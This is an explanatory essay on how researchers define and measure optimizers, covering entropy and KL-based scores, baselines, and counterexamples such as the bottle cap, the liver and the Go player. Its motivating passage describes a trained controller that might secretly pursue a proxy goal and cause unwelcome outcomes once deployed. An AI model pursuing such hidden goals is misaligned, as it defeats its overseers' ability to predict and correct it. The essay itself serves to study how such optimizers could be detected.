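# Defining Optimizers: Information and Counterfactual Responsiveness

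## What a definition of an optimizer must do, and the concepts it uses

In computer science, an optimization algorithm searches for the input that makes a mathematical function largest or smallest. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are, use *optimization* more broadly to mean the movement of some part of the world toward states that rank high on some ordering. An *optimizer* is the part of a system responsible for that movement. A standard example is a chess player who steers the board toward checkmate. An *agent* is an optimizer that selects actions for their effects, and behaviour is *goal-directed* when the outcomes it tends to produce explain it.

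These glosses are hard to apply. A thermostat helps keep a room warm, a bottle cap helps keep water in the bottle, a liver helps keep its owner alive, a ball in a valley comes to rest at the bottom, and a chess player wins. Each makes its outcome more likely than it would otherwise be, but only some seem to be aiming at it. Most people would say that the chess player is and the bottle cap isn't, but it is surprisingly hard to give a reason that also works for the other three.

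Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, wanted a definition of an optimizer for a practical reason. Suppose a programmer uses reinforcement learning, a training method driven by numerical rewards, to select a controller, which is a neural network that takes in a percept and returns an action. Unknown to the programmer, the controller might run its own optimization and choose actions that score well on some metric that has so far correlated with the reward. Once deployed, it could bring about unwelcome outcomes. Filan would like people to be able to read an algorithm and tell whether it optimizes before they run it.

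### Whether, how much, and which part

Discussions of the problem often treat three questions as one: whether optimization is happening, how much, and which part of the world is doing it. For example, *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) combines the first two in a single question about how to measure optimization inside a system. The three are worth separating because each needs a different kind of answer.

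Optimization is a property of a whole system over time. For example, a ball and the valley it rolls in together tend toward a small set of resting places. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls such a system an *optimizing system*, without assuming that any part of it directs the process.

The measured amount of optimization depends on the chosen ordering of states and the chosen *baseline*, the distribution over outcomes to expect if the supposed optimizer were absent or inactive. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair imagines space probes that land on a foggy planet, roll far from their landing spots and collect in clusters. This is very surprising to an observer who expected the probes to stay put. An observer who already knows that the ground is full of craters expects the clusters, and relative to that expectation little optimization has occurred. Altair accepts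 that the amount is relative to what one cares about measuring against.

*Optimizer*, a reference entry from the research group Dovetail, offers a test for which part of a system is doing the optimizing. The test compares two states of the system that differ only in one region. If the system optimizes from one state and not from the other, that is good evidence for crediting the region. The group concedes that this may not be sufficient. For example, a controller that is currently off might be wired to two switches, like a staircase lamp, so that flipping either switch turns it on and flipping both leaves it off. The test credits each switch separately but not the pair, though hardly anyone would say that a switch is doing the optimizing.

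Flint would drop the question of which part of a living body does the optimizing. In his view, it is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That seems right for many natural systems, but it seems to dismiss the question too soon for the case that worries Filan, a program in a computer. A program has an identifiable boundary, so an engineer can swap it for another program, keep its surroundings fixed, and see whether the tendency toward the target remains.

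### What a definition should deliver

A definition of an optimizer must at least classify the clear cases correctly. Altair keeps a list of examples that a framework should be able to handle, including numerical optimization, a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle with and without its cap, an ideal gas at equilibrium, biological evolution, humans and the entire universe. Intuition gives a clear answer for only some of these. *Defining optimization*, another Dovetail entry, accepts that any system with an attractor (a set of states into which nearby trajectories fall) contains optimization, but grants that very simple ones are poor examples of what interests people. A definition can therefore defensibly count the ball as an optimizer, though counting the bottle cap as one would be a mark against it.

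A definition must also deal with trivial goals. Whatever a system does, someone can afterwards write down an ordering that ranks that behavior first, and by that ordering the system has optimized perfectly. Utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent, have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. If its utility is defined as 1 whenever it does what it in fact does, every twitch maximizes utility.

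Such a goal only restates the behaviour. Suppose the creature twitches left or right twenty times. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, a little over a million, so specifying the actual one generally takes 20 bits, as many as listing the twitches. By contrast, "win the game" is much shorter than a list of a chess player's moves, and it also narrows down the moves the player has yet to make.

Writers disagree somewhat about how much damage the problem does. *Defining optimization* treats it as something to clarify rather than a serious threat. In a comment under his draft, Altair grants that the draft's framework has the problem, since it takes any ordering as an input, but he considers the problem solved and points to another of his drafts for the answer.

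Reading the goal off the system instead of supplying it raises a different difficulty, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) illustrate in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse in a maze. The mouse heads for the cheese, but its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how, in general, anyone can distinguish a goal described by *n* propositions from one described by the same propositions and one more. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, similarly reports that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so behaviour cannot reveal both without further assumptions.

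Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion than the mouse example supports. Their questions show that behaviour rarely singles out one goal, but comparing hypotheses can be informative even when none is uniquely right. If a mouse changes course each time someone moves the cheese, that is evidence that cheese matters to it, even if nobody can say whether a different cheese would have done as well.

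*Defining optimization* separates a definition, which settles in principle whether a system is optimizing, from an effective method for finding out, which may need approximations or assumptions about the system. Filan wants to determine from the source code alone whether a system is an optimizer. He therefore rejects defining an optimizer as a system whose behaviour people cannot usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it pursues an objective. Anyone who has the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so the definition fails in the situation he cares about. The essay *Optimizers to define or not to define* has the same aim, which it calls an "optimizer detector". It proposes criteria based on information but concedes that applying them still requires observing the system in action.

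None of these writers claims that the field has agreed on a definition. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no one had developed the kind of definition he asked for. *Defining optimization* opens by saying that there is no currently accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and Dovetail's *Optimization* adds that researchers do not agree on the informal idea either. In September 2026 Levine was still asking what increases along the scale from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being. "Pending a definition", he points to an existing measure, the *time horizon* of an AI system, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, at which the system succeeds about half the time. On a suite of software tasks it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. Levine notes that the time horizon is a measure of behaviour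 and does not settle what a goal or a belief is.

### The tools

The proposed criteria use concepts from probability theory and the study of causation, and one example can illustrate them all. It rains on half of all days. A careless traveller looks out of the window each morning and takes an umbrella on three quarters of the rainy days and one quarter of the dry ones. The traveller gets soaked only when it rains and the umbrella is at home.

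*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a variable. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, which comes to 1 bit for the fall of a fair coin and 3 bits for one of eight equally likely states. Entropy averages the surprise over all outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The weather in the example has an entropy of 1 bit. In a drier town, where it rains one day in four, the entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. The weather there is less uncertain because "no rain" is usually a good guess.

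*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a colleague in a windowless office sees the traveller arrive. The colleague should put the chance of rain at ¾ if the traveller has an umbrella and at ¼ if not. Either way, 0.81 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information between umbrella and rain is about 0.19 bits.

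*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly one probability distribution, s, approximates another, r:

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(x) log₂ [r(x)/s(x)]

Levine explains the divergence as the mean excess surprise of an observer who believes s when the truth is r. Someone who moves from the drier town to the one where it rains on half of days, but still expects rain one day in four, has an average of ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾), or about 0.21 bits, of extra surprise a day. Someone who moves the other way and keeps their old expectation has about 0.19. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, but it is not a distance in the usual sense because it is not symmetric. It can be used to compare the outcomes that occur when a system is present with the baseline. Mutual information is an average of such divergences. The colleague's belief after seeing the traveller diverges from the belief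 beforehand by 0.19 bits whether or not there is an umbrella, so the average is also 0.19 bits.

A *causal graph* represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Arrows run here from rain to umbrella, from rain to soaking, and from umbrella to soaking. Every variable has a mechanism, which gives its probabilities once the variables that point to it are known, and multiplying the mechanisms gives the probability of any complete course of events:

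p(rain, umbrella, soaking) = p(rain) × p(umbrella | rain) × p(soaking | rain, umbrella)

The chance that it rains, the umbrella is at home and the traveller gets soaked is ½ × ¼ × 1, or one in eight.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Levine gives the example of a smoke machine. Seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but making smoke with the machine need not. In the traveller's case, the traveller gets soaked on one in four of the days when the colleague sees no umbrella, because most of those days are dry. If a thief removed the umbrella every morning, the traveller would get soaked on one day in two. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first probability is P(soaking | no umbrella) and the second is P(soaking | do(no umbrella)). Crediting the umbrella with keeping the traveller dry requires the second probability,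 because it describes what would happen if the umbrella were taken away.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Levine writes it π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the system has seen and done so far. The traveller's policy needs only two numbers, ¾ for rainy mornings and ¼ for dry ones. Other policies in the same weather would give other results:

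| Policy | Mutual information between rain and umbrella | Chance of a soaking |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the umbrella | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Always take it | 0 bits | 0 |
| Take it only when it rains | 1 bit | 0 |
| Take it only when it is dry | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Take it on ¾ of rainy and ¼ of dry days | 0.19 bits | 1/8 |

Always taking the umbrella keeps the traveller as dry as taking it only in the rain, and it requires no information about the weather. Taking it only on dry days involves a full bit of information but keeps the traveller no drier than never taking it. We would need a different intervention to test whether the traveller carries the umbrella in order to stay dry. We could cut holes in it, make sure the traveller knows about them, and see whether the traveller still takes it.

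## Scoring an outcome against what would have happened anyway

Credit for an outcome should depend on how likely the outcome was anyway. For example, staying dry takes no skill in a town where it never rains. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a measure that turns this likelihood directly into a score. Most people who made later proposals built on his measure or argued with it.

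### Bits of improbability

To calculate the score, rank the possible outcomes by the supposed optimizer's preferences. Then find the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, and take the negative logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

If eight outcomes are equally likely, achieving the best scores 3 bits, the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and the worst scores 0 bits. Each extra bit means the baseline chance of doing at least as well is half as large.

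Yudkowsky allows simply counting the outcomes when their number is finite. Counting can give a misleading score if the list includes outcomes that were never going to happen. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several measures of this kind, imagines a list with one entry for the laws of physics continuing to hold and a huge number of entries for different ways of breaking them. If there were 1,023 such violations, a universe that carried on as usual would score 10 bits under an ordering that ranks unbroken physics highest. Weighting the outcomes by their baseline probability removes those bits, because the violations have almost no probability.

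The score rates a result and may not reflect the effort or intelligence behind it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post gave several examples. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads scores about 1 bit, because about half of all flips would have satisfied that goal anyway. The score is the same even if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. Someone who happens to know the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about less likely outcomes than Einstein could, without being any smarter.

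Another commenter compares two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. One string must have no two neighbouring bits that differ, and the other must sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings pass the first test, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make a nice song, so the song scores less, even though it takes far more work than the uniform string, which a few lines of code can write. Yudkowsky answers that the uniform string looks easy only because people spot the pattern immediately. Someone who had to submit random strings, and learned only whether each one passed, would find it much harder to produce than the song. The score therefore measures how hard the target is to hit blind. This is a coherent measure, but it is little use for judging how capable an optimizer is unless one also knows how it found the solution.

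One commenter likes that scores for independent systems add up. If a robot solves two puzzles, each with eight equally likely states, it earns 3 bits for each. Both puzzles would end up solved by chance 1 time in 64, so the joint score is 6 bits. The same commenter finds it strange that the robot should count as twice as powerful for doing the same thing twice. Dovetail avoids this by using "optimization power" only for optimization per unit of time, just as power in physics is energy per unit of time. Separate scores also don't always sum to the joint score. If the robot reaches the second-best state of each puzzle, the separate scores sum to 4 bits. But if the joint ordering ranks pairs of states by the sum of their two places, 6 of the 64 pairs do at least as well, and the joint score is only 3.4 bits.

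Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised an observer would be if there were no optimizer around, and takes a high score as strong evidence that there is one. A commenter objects that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing interesting is going on. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though the baseline produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. The objection seems correct, because how strongly an outcome supports an optimizer depends on its probability both with and without one, and the score only reflects the probability without one.

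### What happens when the score is averaged

Few actions guarantee a single outcome, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it might produce. The averages behave oddly. Suppose a good outcome has a baseline probability of 0.5 and the only alternative is a bad one. The good outcome scores 1 bit and the bad one scores 0, so the average score always equals the probability of the good outcome:

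| Chance of the good outcome after the action | Average score | Average score minus the baseline's own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 0.5 (the action changes nothing) | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 bits | −0.4 bits |

An action that changes nothing scores half a bit, and an action that makes the good outcome five times less likely still gets a positive score. With eight equally likely outcomes, an idle agent scores about 1.09 bits on average. Subtracting the baseline's average score gives an action that changes nothing a score of zero, as the last column shows.

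The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, and subtraction doesn't fix this. Suppose that for a chess player a loss is worth 0, a draw 3 and a win 4. At baseline each result has a probability of one third, so a win scores 1.58 bits, a draw 0.58 and a loss 0. A cautious player who always draws gets an average utility of 3 and an average score of 0.58 bits. A reckless player who wins half the games and loses the other half gets a lower average utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits.

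*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering of outcomes can't settle this kind of comparison. Ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss doesn't determine whether a certain draw is better than an even chance of winning or losing. Averaging the bits gives an answer, but only by treating rarity as value. The reckless player scores higher because wins are rare at baseline, regardless of how much the player values winning.

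Altair, by contrast, argues in a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that optimization is only about a state going up an ordering, and that utilities become necessary when an agent has to choose between actions with uncertain results. This is a reasonable defence of scoring a single outcome from its rank, but not of the averages, which already compare gambles.

### Utility as description length

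Utilities are awkward to use in a measure because their scale is arbitrary. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. The choices don't determine the function's zero or unit, which can be set freely, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A chess player who assigns utilities of 0, 3 and 4 to a loss, a draw and a win makes the same choices as one who assigns 10, 16 and 18, so a good measure should give them the same score.

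*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first tries replacing the share of baseline probability with a share of baseline expected utility, measured up from the worst outcome. In the chess example, wins supply 4/7 of the total, so a win scores 0.81 bits. Changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't affect the score, but adding an imaginary outcome does. If someone adds an outcome with utility −1,000 and no chance of occurring, a win's score rises to 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's original measure, which the new one approaches as the imaginary outcome gets worse. The post incorrectly warns that such additions can make the score as low as one likes. The change is still a fault, since an outcome that cannot happen shouldn't affect the score.

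Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, connects utility to bits by another route in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that its designer expects often. If a model assigns an outcome the probability q(x), the best code for that model describes the outcome in −log₂ q(x) bits. Wentworth chooses a model that treats better outcomes as more probable. With logarithms to base 2, it is:

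q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. Taking logarithms gives the length of each description:

−log₂ q(x) = −u(x) + log₂ Σ 2^u(y)

The last term is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. The chess results come out as follows:

| Result | Utility | Probability in the model | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
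| Loss | 0 | 1/25 | 4.64 bits |
| Draw | 3 | 8/25 | 1.64 bits |
| Win | 4 | 16/25 | 0.64 bits |

The cautious player's results take 1.64 bits to describe and the reckless player's take 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference matches the one-unit difference in their expected utilities. Since the same holds for any pair of actions, maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected description length are the same problem. Wentworth illustrates this with Flint's example of a building site. Under a model that assigns high probability to a house, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one, so the builders compress the site's description by turning the lumber into a house.

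But the number of bits depends on the unit of utility. If the utilities are 0, 6 and 8 instead, the player has the same preferences and makes the same choices, yet the difference between the cautious and reckless results is now two bits. Wentworth himself notes that each utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for every choice of scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is exact but doesn't give a useful way to measure optimization in bits, because the extra bits are just extra units of utility.

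Wentworth splits the expected description length into the entropy of the results plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the results from the model. Optimizing therefore means making the world more predictable and more like the model. In the chess example, the divergence is 1.64 bits for both players, so the reckless player's extra bit is all entropy. Doubling the utilities raises the total gap between the players to two bits but leaves the entropy at one, so the split also depends on the scale of the utilities.

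A player who could choose freely would always win, because a win takes 0.64 bits to describe, whereas the model's mixture of results takes 1.12 on average. So the model is not a target that the optimizer tries to match. Matching it is the best policy only when something holds the entropy fixed, and Wentworth shows how to add variables to a problem to make this happen.

Some of the objections under the post concern whether compression tracks anything people care about. One commenter imagines a world of 100 bits in which someone likes three quarters of all states. Satisfying this person shrinks the set of possible states by only 0.42 bits, however much they hate the remaining quarter. Wentworth considers this a feature, since someone so easy to please doesn't need much optimization. The same commenter then imagines ten heavy rocks and a wall of cubby-holes. Filling the top row narrows down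 the rocks' positions as much as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Wentworth replies that energy matters because people could have used it to improve something else, so a full account would include the rest of the world. That may well be true, but nobody can calculate such an account for a wall of rocks.

### Six requirements and what they leave

The mathematician Claude Shannon put information on a precise footing by listing the properties a measure of it should have. The writers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried the same for optimization in a sequel, published in August 2023. Their measure takes in a baseline distribution, the distribution that an action achieves, and a utility function. They ask for six formal properties, of which the average of Yudkowsky's score has three:

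| Requirement | What it asks | Does Yudkowsky's average meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | No |
| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores 0 | No |
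| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | No |
| Convex-linearity | Choosing between two actions at random scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes |

Continuity fails because of ties. If the third best of eight outcomes improves until it is as good as the second, the score for achieving the second drops abruptly from 2 bits to 1.42. The example of the cautious and reckless chess players violates strict monotonicity, and its utilities and probabilities come from the sequel's counterexample.

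A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Among other things, it should do more than restate expected utility.

Proposition 1 of the sequel shows that any score meeting all six formal requirements must be the action's expected utility minus the baseline's, measured in some unit. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these outcome scores must rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the outcome scores are the original utilities with a new zero and a new unit. The requirement about unchanged expected utility fixes the zero at the baseline's expected utility, so only the unit remains open. The two invariance requirements ensure that the unit doesn't depend on how someone writes the utilities down.

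One measure that qualifies divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. An action that raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.4. The cautious chess player scores 0.17 and the reckless one −0.08, because the baseline gives an expected utility of 2.33. These scores are sensible, but anyone with the expected utilities could calculate them without a theory of optimization.

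The result leaves room for an interesting measure, because the unit may depend on the baseline in subtle ways. The writers call the proposition "moderately strong evidence" that the six requirements conflict with the seventh. One measure the result allows, suggested in the comments under their earlier post, expresses the gain in standard deviations of utility under the baseline. The move from 0.5 to 0.9 then scores 0.8, and a certain success scores 45 if its baseline chance was 1 in 2,048. This measure meets the six requirements as long as the baseline has some spread. It is also a standard way to report the size of an effect in statistics, and many people would find that useful enough, even if it is not the discovery the writers hoped for.

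Altair's first attempt, from 2012, shows the problem with a measure that lacks invariance. In the sequel's version, the measure divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline expected utility. If the good and bad outcomes are worth 1 and 0, raising the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.8. If they are worth 10.5 and 9.5, which represents the same preferences, the same change scores 0.04.

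Readers also questioned the requirements. One described a person who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or, for less money, rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, though the robbery may be much harder. A reply suggested that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. This is a disagreement about what "optimization" should mean. Yudkowsky's measure is based on how hard an outcome is to reach by chance, while the sequel's requirements are based on how much the outcome is worth, and there is no reason to expect one number to measure both.

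### The least disturbance that would do as well

Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal, which the sequel develops, starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, without regard to whether the change is good. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of disturbance, an improvement scores:

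OP = min KL(p‖p′)

where p is the baseline and p′ ranges over all distributions with expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. In the example with two outcomes, no distribution closer to the baseline does as well as the achieved one, so the minimum is the divergence between 0.5 and 0.9:

½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

An action that changes nothing scores 0. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is that of the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to where it started.

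Because the measure takes the minimum, an optimizer gets no credit for changing the baseline more than its expected utility requires. The cautious chess player never wins or loses, which is far from the baseline. However, a mixture of one sixth losses, one third draws and one half wins has the same expected utility of 3 and diverges from the baseline by only 0.14 bits, so the cautious player scores 0.14. The reckless player scores about −0.02, so the measure now ranks the two players in the same order as their expected utilities.

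Garrabrant's measure fails convex-linearity but meets the other five formal requirements. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the action worth 0.74 bits or do nothing. The chance of the good outcome is then 0.7, which scores 0.13 bits rather than the 0.37 that averaging would give. As a result, the measure applies only to distributions. It can score a player's record or prospects, but not a single game the player just won. The sequel compares this to having entropy without a notion of information.

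The direction of the divergence matters too. In the direction the sequel uses, a guaranteed success scores infinitely many bits whenever the baseline leaves any chance of failure, so always carrying an umbrella would get an infinite score for keeping the traveller dry. With the two distributions swapped, raising the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.53 bits, and guaranteeing it scores 1 bit, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. The sequel says that other notions of disturbance are possible, and the swapped version seems more natural for measuring reliable optimizers.

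### Where the baseline comes from

Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's measures both take the baseline as given, and the traveller with the umbrella shows how much the score depends on it. Staying dry today scores 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure if the baseline is never carrying an umbrella, which keeps the traveller dry half the time. It scores 0.42 bits if the baseline is tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to carry one, and 0 bits if the baseline is always carrying one. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* proposes fixing a reference agent, for instance one that never interferes, and using its results as the baseline for all other agents. This makes scores comparable, but someone still has to pick the reference agent and decide what counts as not interfering.

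A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers the choice of baseline to be "the entire problem". A good measure should reflect that getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley. A baseline on which tacos are rarer in deserts would do this, but to construct it we must already know what makes tacos easy or hard to get, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure.

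In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) finds a further difficulty in one of Yudkowsky's examples. A local friend is driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the friend's turns but can confidently predict that they will arrive. The friend gets credit only if the baseline makes arrival unlikely, and an obvious baseline is the friend turning at random. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route leads to the airport, arriving scores almost 16 bits.

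This baseline doesn't describe anything the visitor believes. If the visitor imagines the friend turning left at the next junction instead of right, the visitor will assume that left is also a good route, because the friend knows the city, and will still expect to arrive. Arriving then scores close to 0 bits. To get 16 bits, the visitor must forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", because someone has to identify the agent before forgetting it. He therefore regards the measure as a sanity check on agents that someone has already identified.

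This limits the measure's usefulness to Filan, who wants to find optimizers inside programs. An engineer can delete an entire program and see what happens without knowing whether it is an agent. But an engineer who worries that training has produced an optimizer somewhere inside the program doesn't know which part to delete.

Garrett Baker, another commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objects to using probabilities at all. It seems wrong to him that learning how an agent works should make its behaviour less optimized, or that a programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up should have to stop calling it an optimization algorithm. By that logic, he says, an observer who knew everything would never see an optimizer. Altair replies that the measure depends on how surprised the observer would be if they assumed no optimizer was present, not on how surprised they actually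 are. Someone who knows about the optimizer will expect it to succeed, but can still work out how unlikely the success would have been without it.

An example from the same discussion supports Altair. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room and believes the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. If the builder becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy and lowers that estimate to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. So more knowledge can make the robot look like a stronger optimizer.

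Baker's worry still points to a real problem. If the observer knows exactly what would have happened without the robot, the baseline probability of a tidy room is either 1, which gives the robot a score of zero, or 0, which gives it infinitely many bits. The score then shows whether the robot made a difference but not how much. A reply in the discussion suggests replacing the imagined alternative with a controlled experiment that records what happens to the same messy room with and without the robot. In a deterministic world with identical setups, this would give the same 0 or infinity. The experiment gives a finite number if the rooms vary. When 1 in 2,048 of them ends up tidy without the robot, the 11 bits describe that collection of rooms and no longer depend on anyone's ignorance, although someone had to choose the collection.

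Altair's broader answer is that people should not treat the score as a definition. On his account, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's formula measures how much has happened, just as length measures how big an object is without defining what an object is. (Altair has since worked on measures that track a system's movement up the ordering over time.) Another commenter was not convinced, because length seems to be a property of the object, while the score seems to depend partly on who supplies the probabilities.

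Altair is right that a measure can be useful before anyone agrees on a definition, and his reply greatly weakens Baker's objection, but not Demski's. Scoring an optimizer, unlike measuring a table, requires first deciding what to imagine removed. Removing a bottle's cap changes what happens to the water, just as removing a chess player changes what happens on the board.

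## Counterexamples: the bottle cap, the liver and the Go player

Comparing what happens with a system to what would have happened without it suggests a definition as well as a score. On this definition, a system S optimizes for a goal G if G comes out much higher with S in place than it would if S did not exist or had its parts in random order. In the notation for interventions:

average G given do(S as it is) ≫ average G given do(S absent or scrambled)

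Filan criticized definitions of this type in 2018. He counted Yudkowsky's among them, and the one in Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015). Both definitions add conditions to the bare comparison, and those conditions affect which counterexamples work.

### Water in the bottle

An open bottle of water will eventually dry out, or someone will knock it over. With the cap screwed on, it stays full much more reliably, so by the bare definition the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Filan, who got the example from Demski, says it doesn't. The cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizer is whoever designed it to keep the water in.

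Filan did not think this example was very compelling, because Yudkowsky requires more than an improbable outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that people should speak of optimization only when no better description makes it unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" predicts just as much. The chess computer Deep Blue, an example from Yudkowsky's earlier post on optimization, is different because an opponent can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. The cap is like the coin, since its shape and stiffness already explain why the water stays in.

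Filan accepts that this clause excludes the cap but is uncomfortable with it, because he thinks a flawed optimizer should still count as one even when its source code makes its flaws easy to predict. Yudkowsky himself calls the clause epistemic rather than physical. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention what the human wants.

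The cap causes more trouble for Oesterheld, who wanted to work out which physical objects have preferences so that an ethical theory could take them into account. He treats a possible goal, u, as a hypothesis that explains why a structure, s, is there, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose s. P(u) is lower for goals that take longer to describe. P(s | u) depends on the alternatives to s, because the probabilities of all the structures that could fill the same space must add up to 1. If nearly any structure would serve the goal equally well, the agent is unlikely to choose s in particular. So an object gets little credit for increasing entropy, which tends to increase with or without it.

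Suppose 1,000 objects would fit on the neck of a bottle and ten of them, including the cap, are watertight. An agent who wants to keep the water in, and picks at random among the ten, chooses the cap with probability 1/10, while an agent who doesn't care chooses it with probability 1/1,000. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the cap's goal is to keep the water in is 99%. If this goal takes ten more bits to describe than indifference does, and each bit halves its prior probability, the figure falls to about 9%. Extending the list to a million objects without adding any watertight ones raises it back to 99%.

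The formula can give the cap a goal because Oesterheld deliberately equates u being the goal of a structure with u having been the goal of an entity that chose the structure. This may be acceptable in an ethical theory that allows very simple objects to have preferences to a small degree. As a definition of an optimizer, however, it fails to distinguish a tool from its maker. It would need to take into account what the cap itself does, beyond being a good choice for somebody else.

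### Money in the bank

Filan also wanted a counterexample that Yudkowsky's clause would not exclude so easily, so he chose his own liver, a complex organ that is hard to describe mechanically. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. The liver therefore easily passes the comparison with absence, and it is close to the best possible liver for making money. Yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance. Filan would rather say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, though he considers this a less precise account of its behaviour.

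One commenter didn't see why "removes toxins" was less precise. Perhaps Filan means that it leaves open how well and how fast the liver works, whereas "does whatever keeps this person earning" rules out nearly every malfunction. However, anyone who knows enough physiology to predict the liver's behavior from the goal of earning could predict it just as well from the goal of keeping its owner alive. If Yudkowsky's clause allows us to compare one goal with another as descriptions, it may rule out money as the liver's goal after all, but the liver would still be an optimizer for health.

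That may well be the right verdict, since Filan grants that his liver "sort of optimises some aspects of my digestion". The definition's fault here, unlike with the cap, is giving the liver far too many goals, whether or not it is right to call it an optimizer. The comparison also makes the liver an optimizer for paying tax, sending emails and buying shoes, because its owner would do less of each without it. The definition does not distinguish a goal from the further consequences of achieving it.

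### The champion behind the chair

The cap and the liver pass the comparison when they shouldn't. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described an optimizer that fails it. He adapted the case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate over determinism and responsibility usually took the principle for granted until about 1970.

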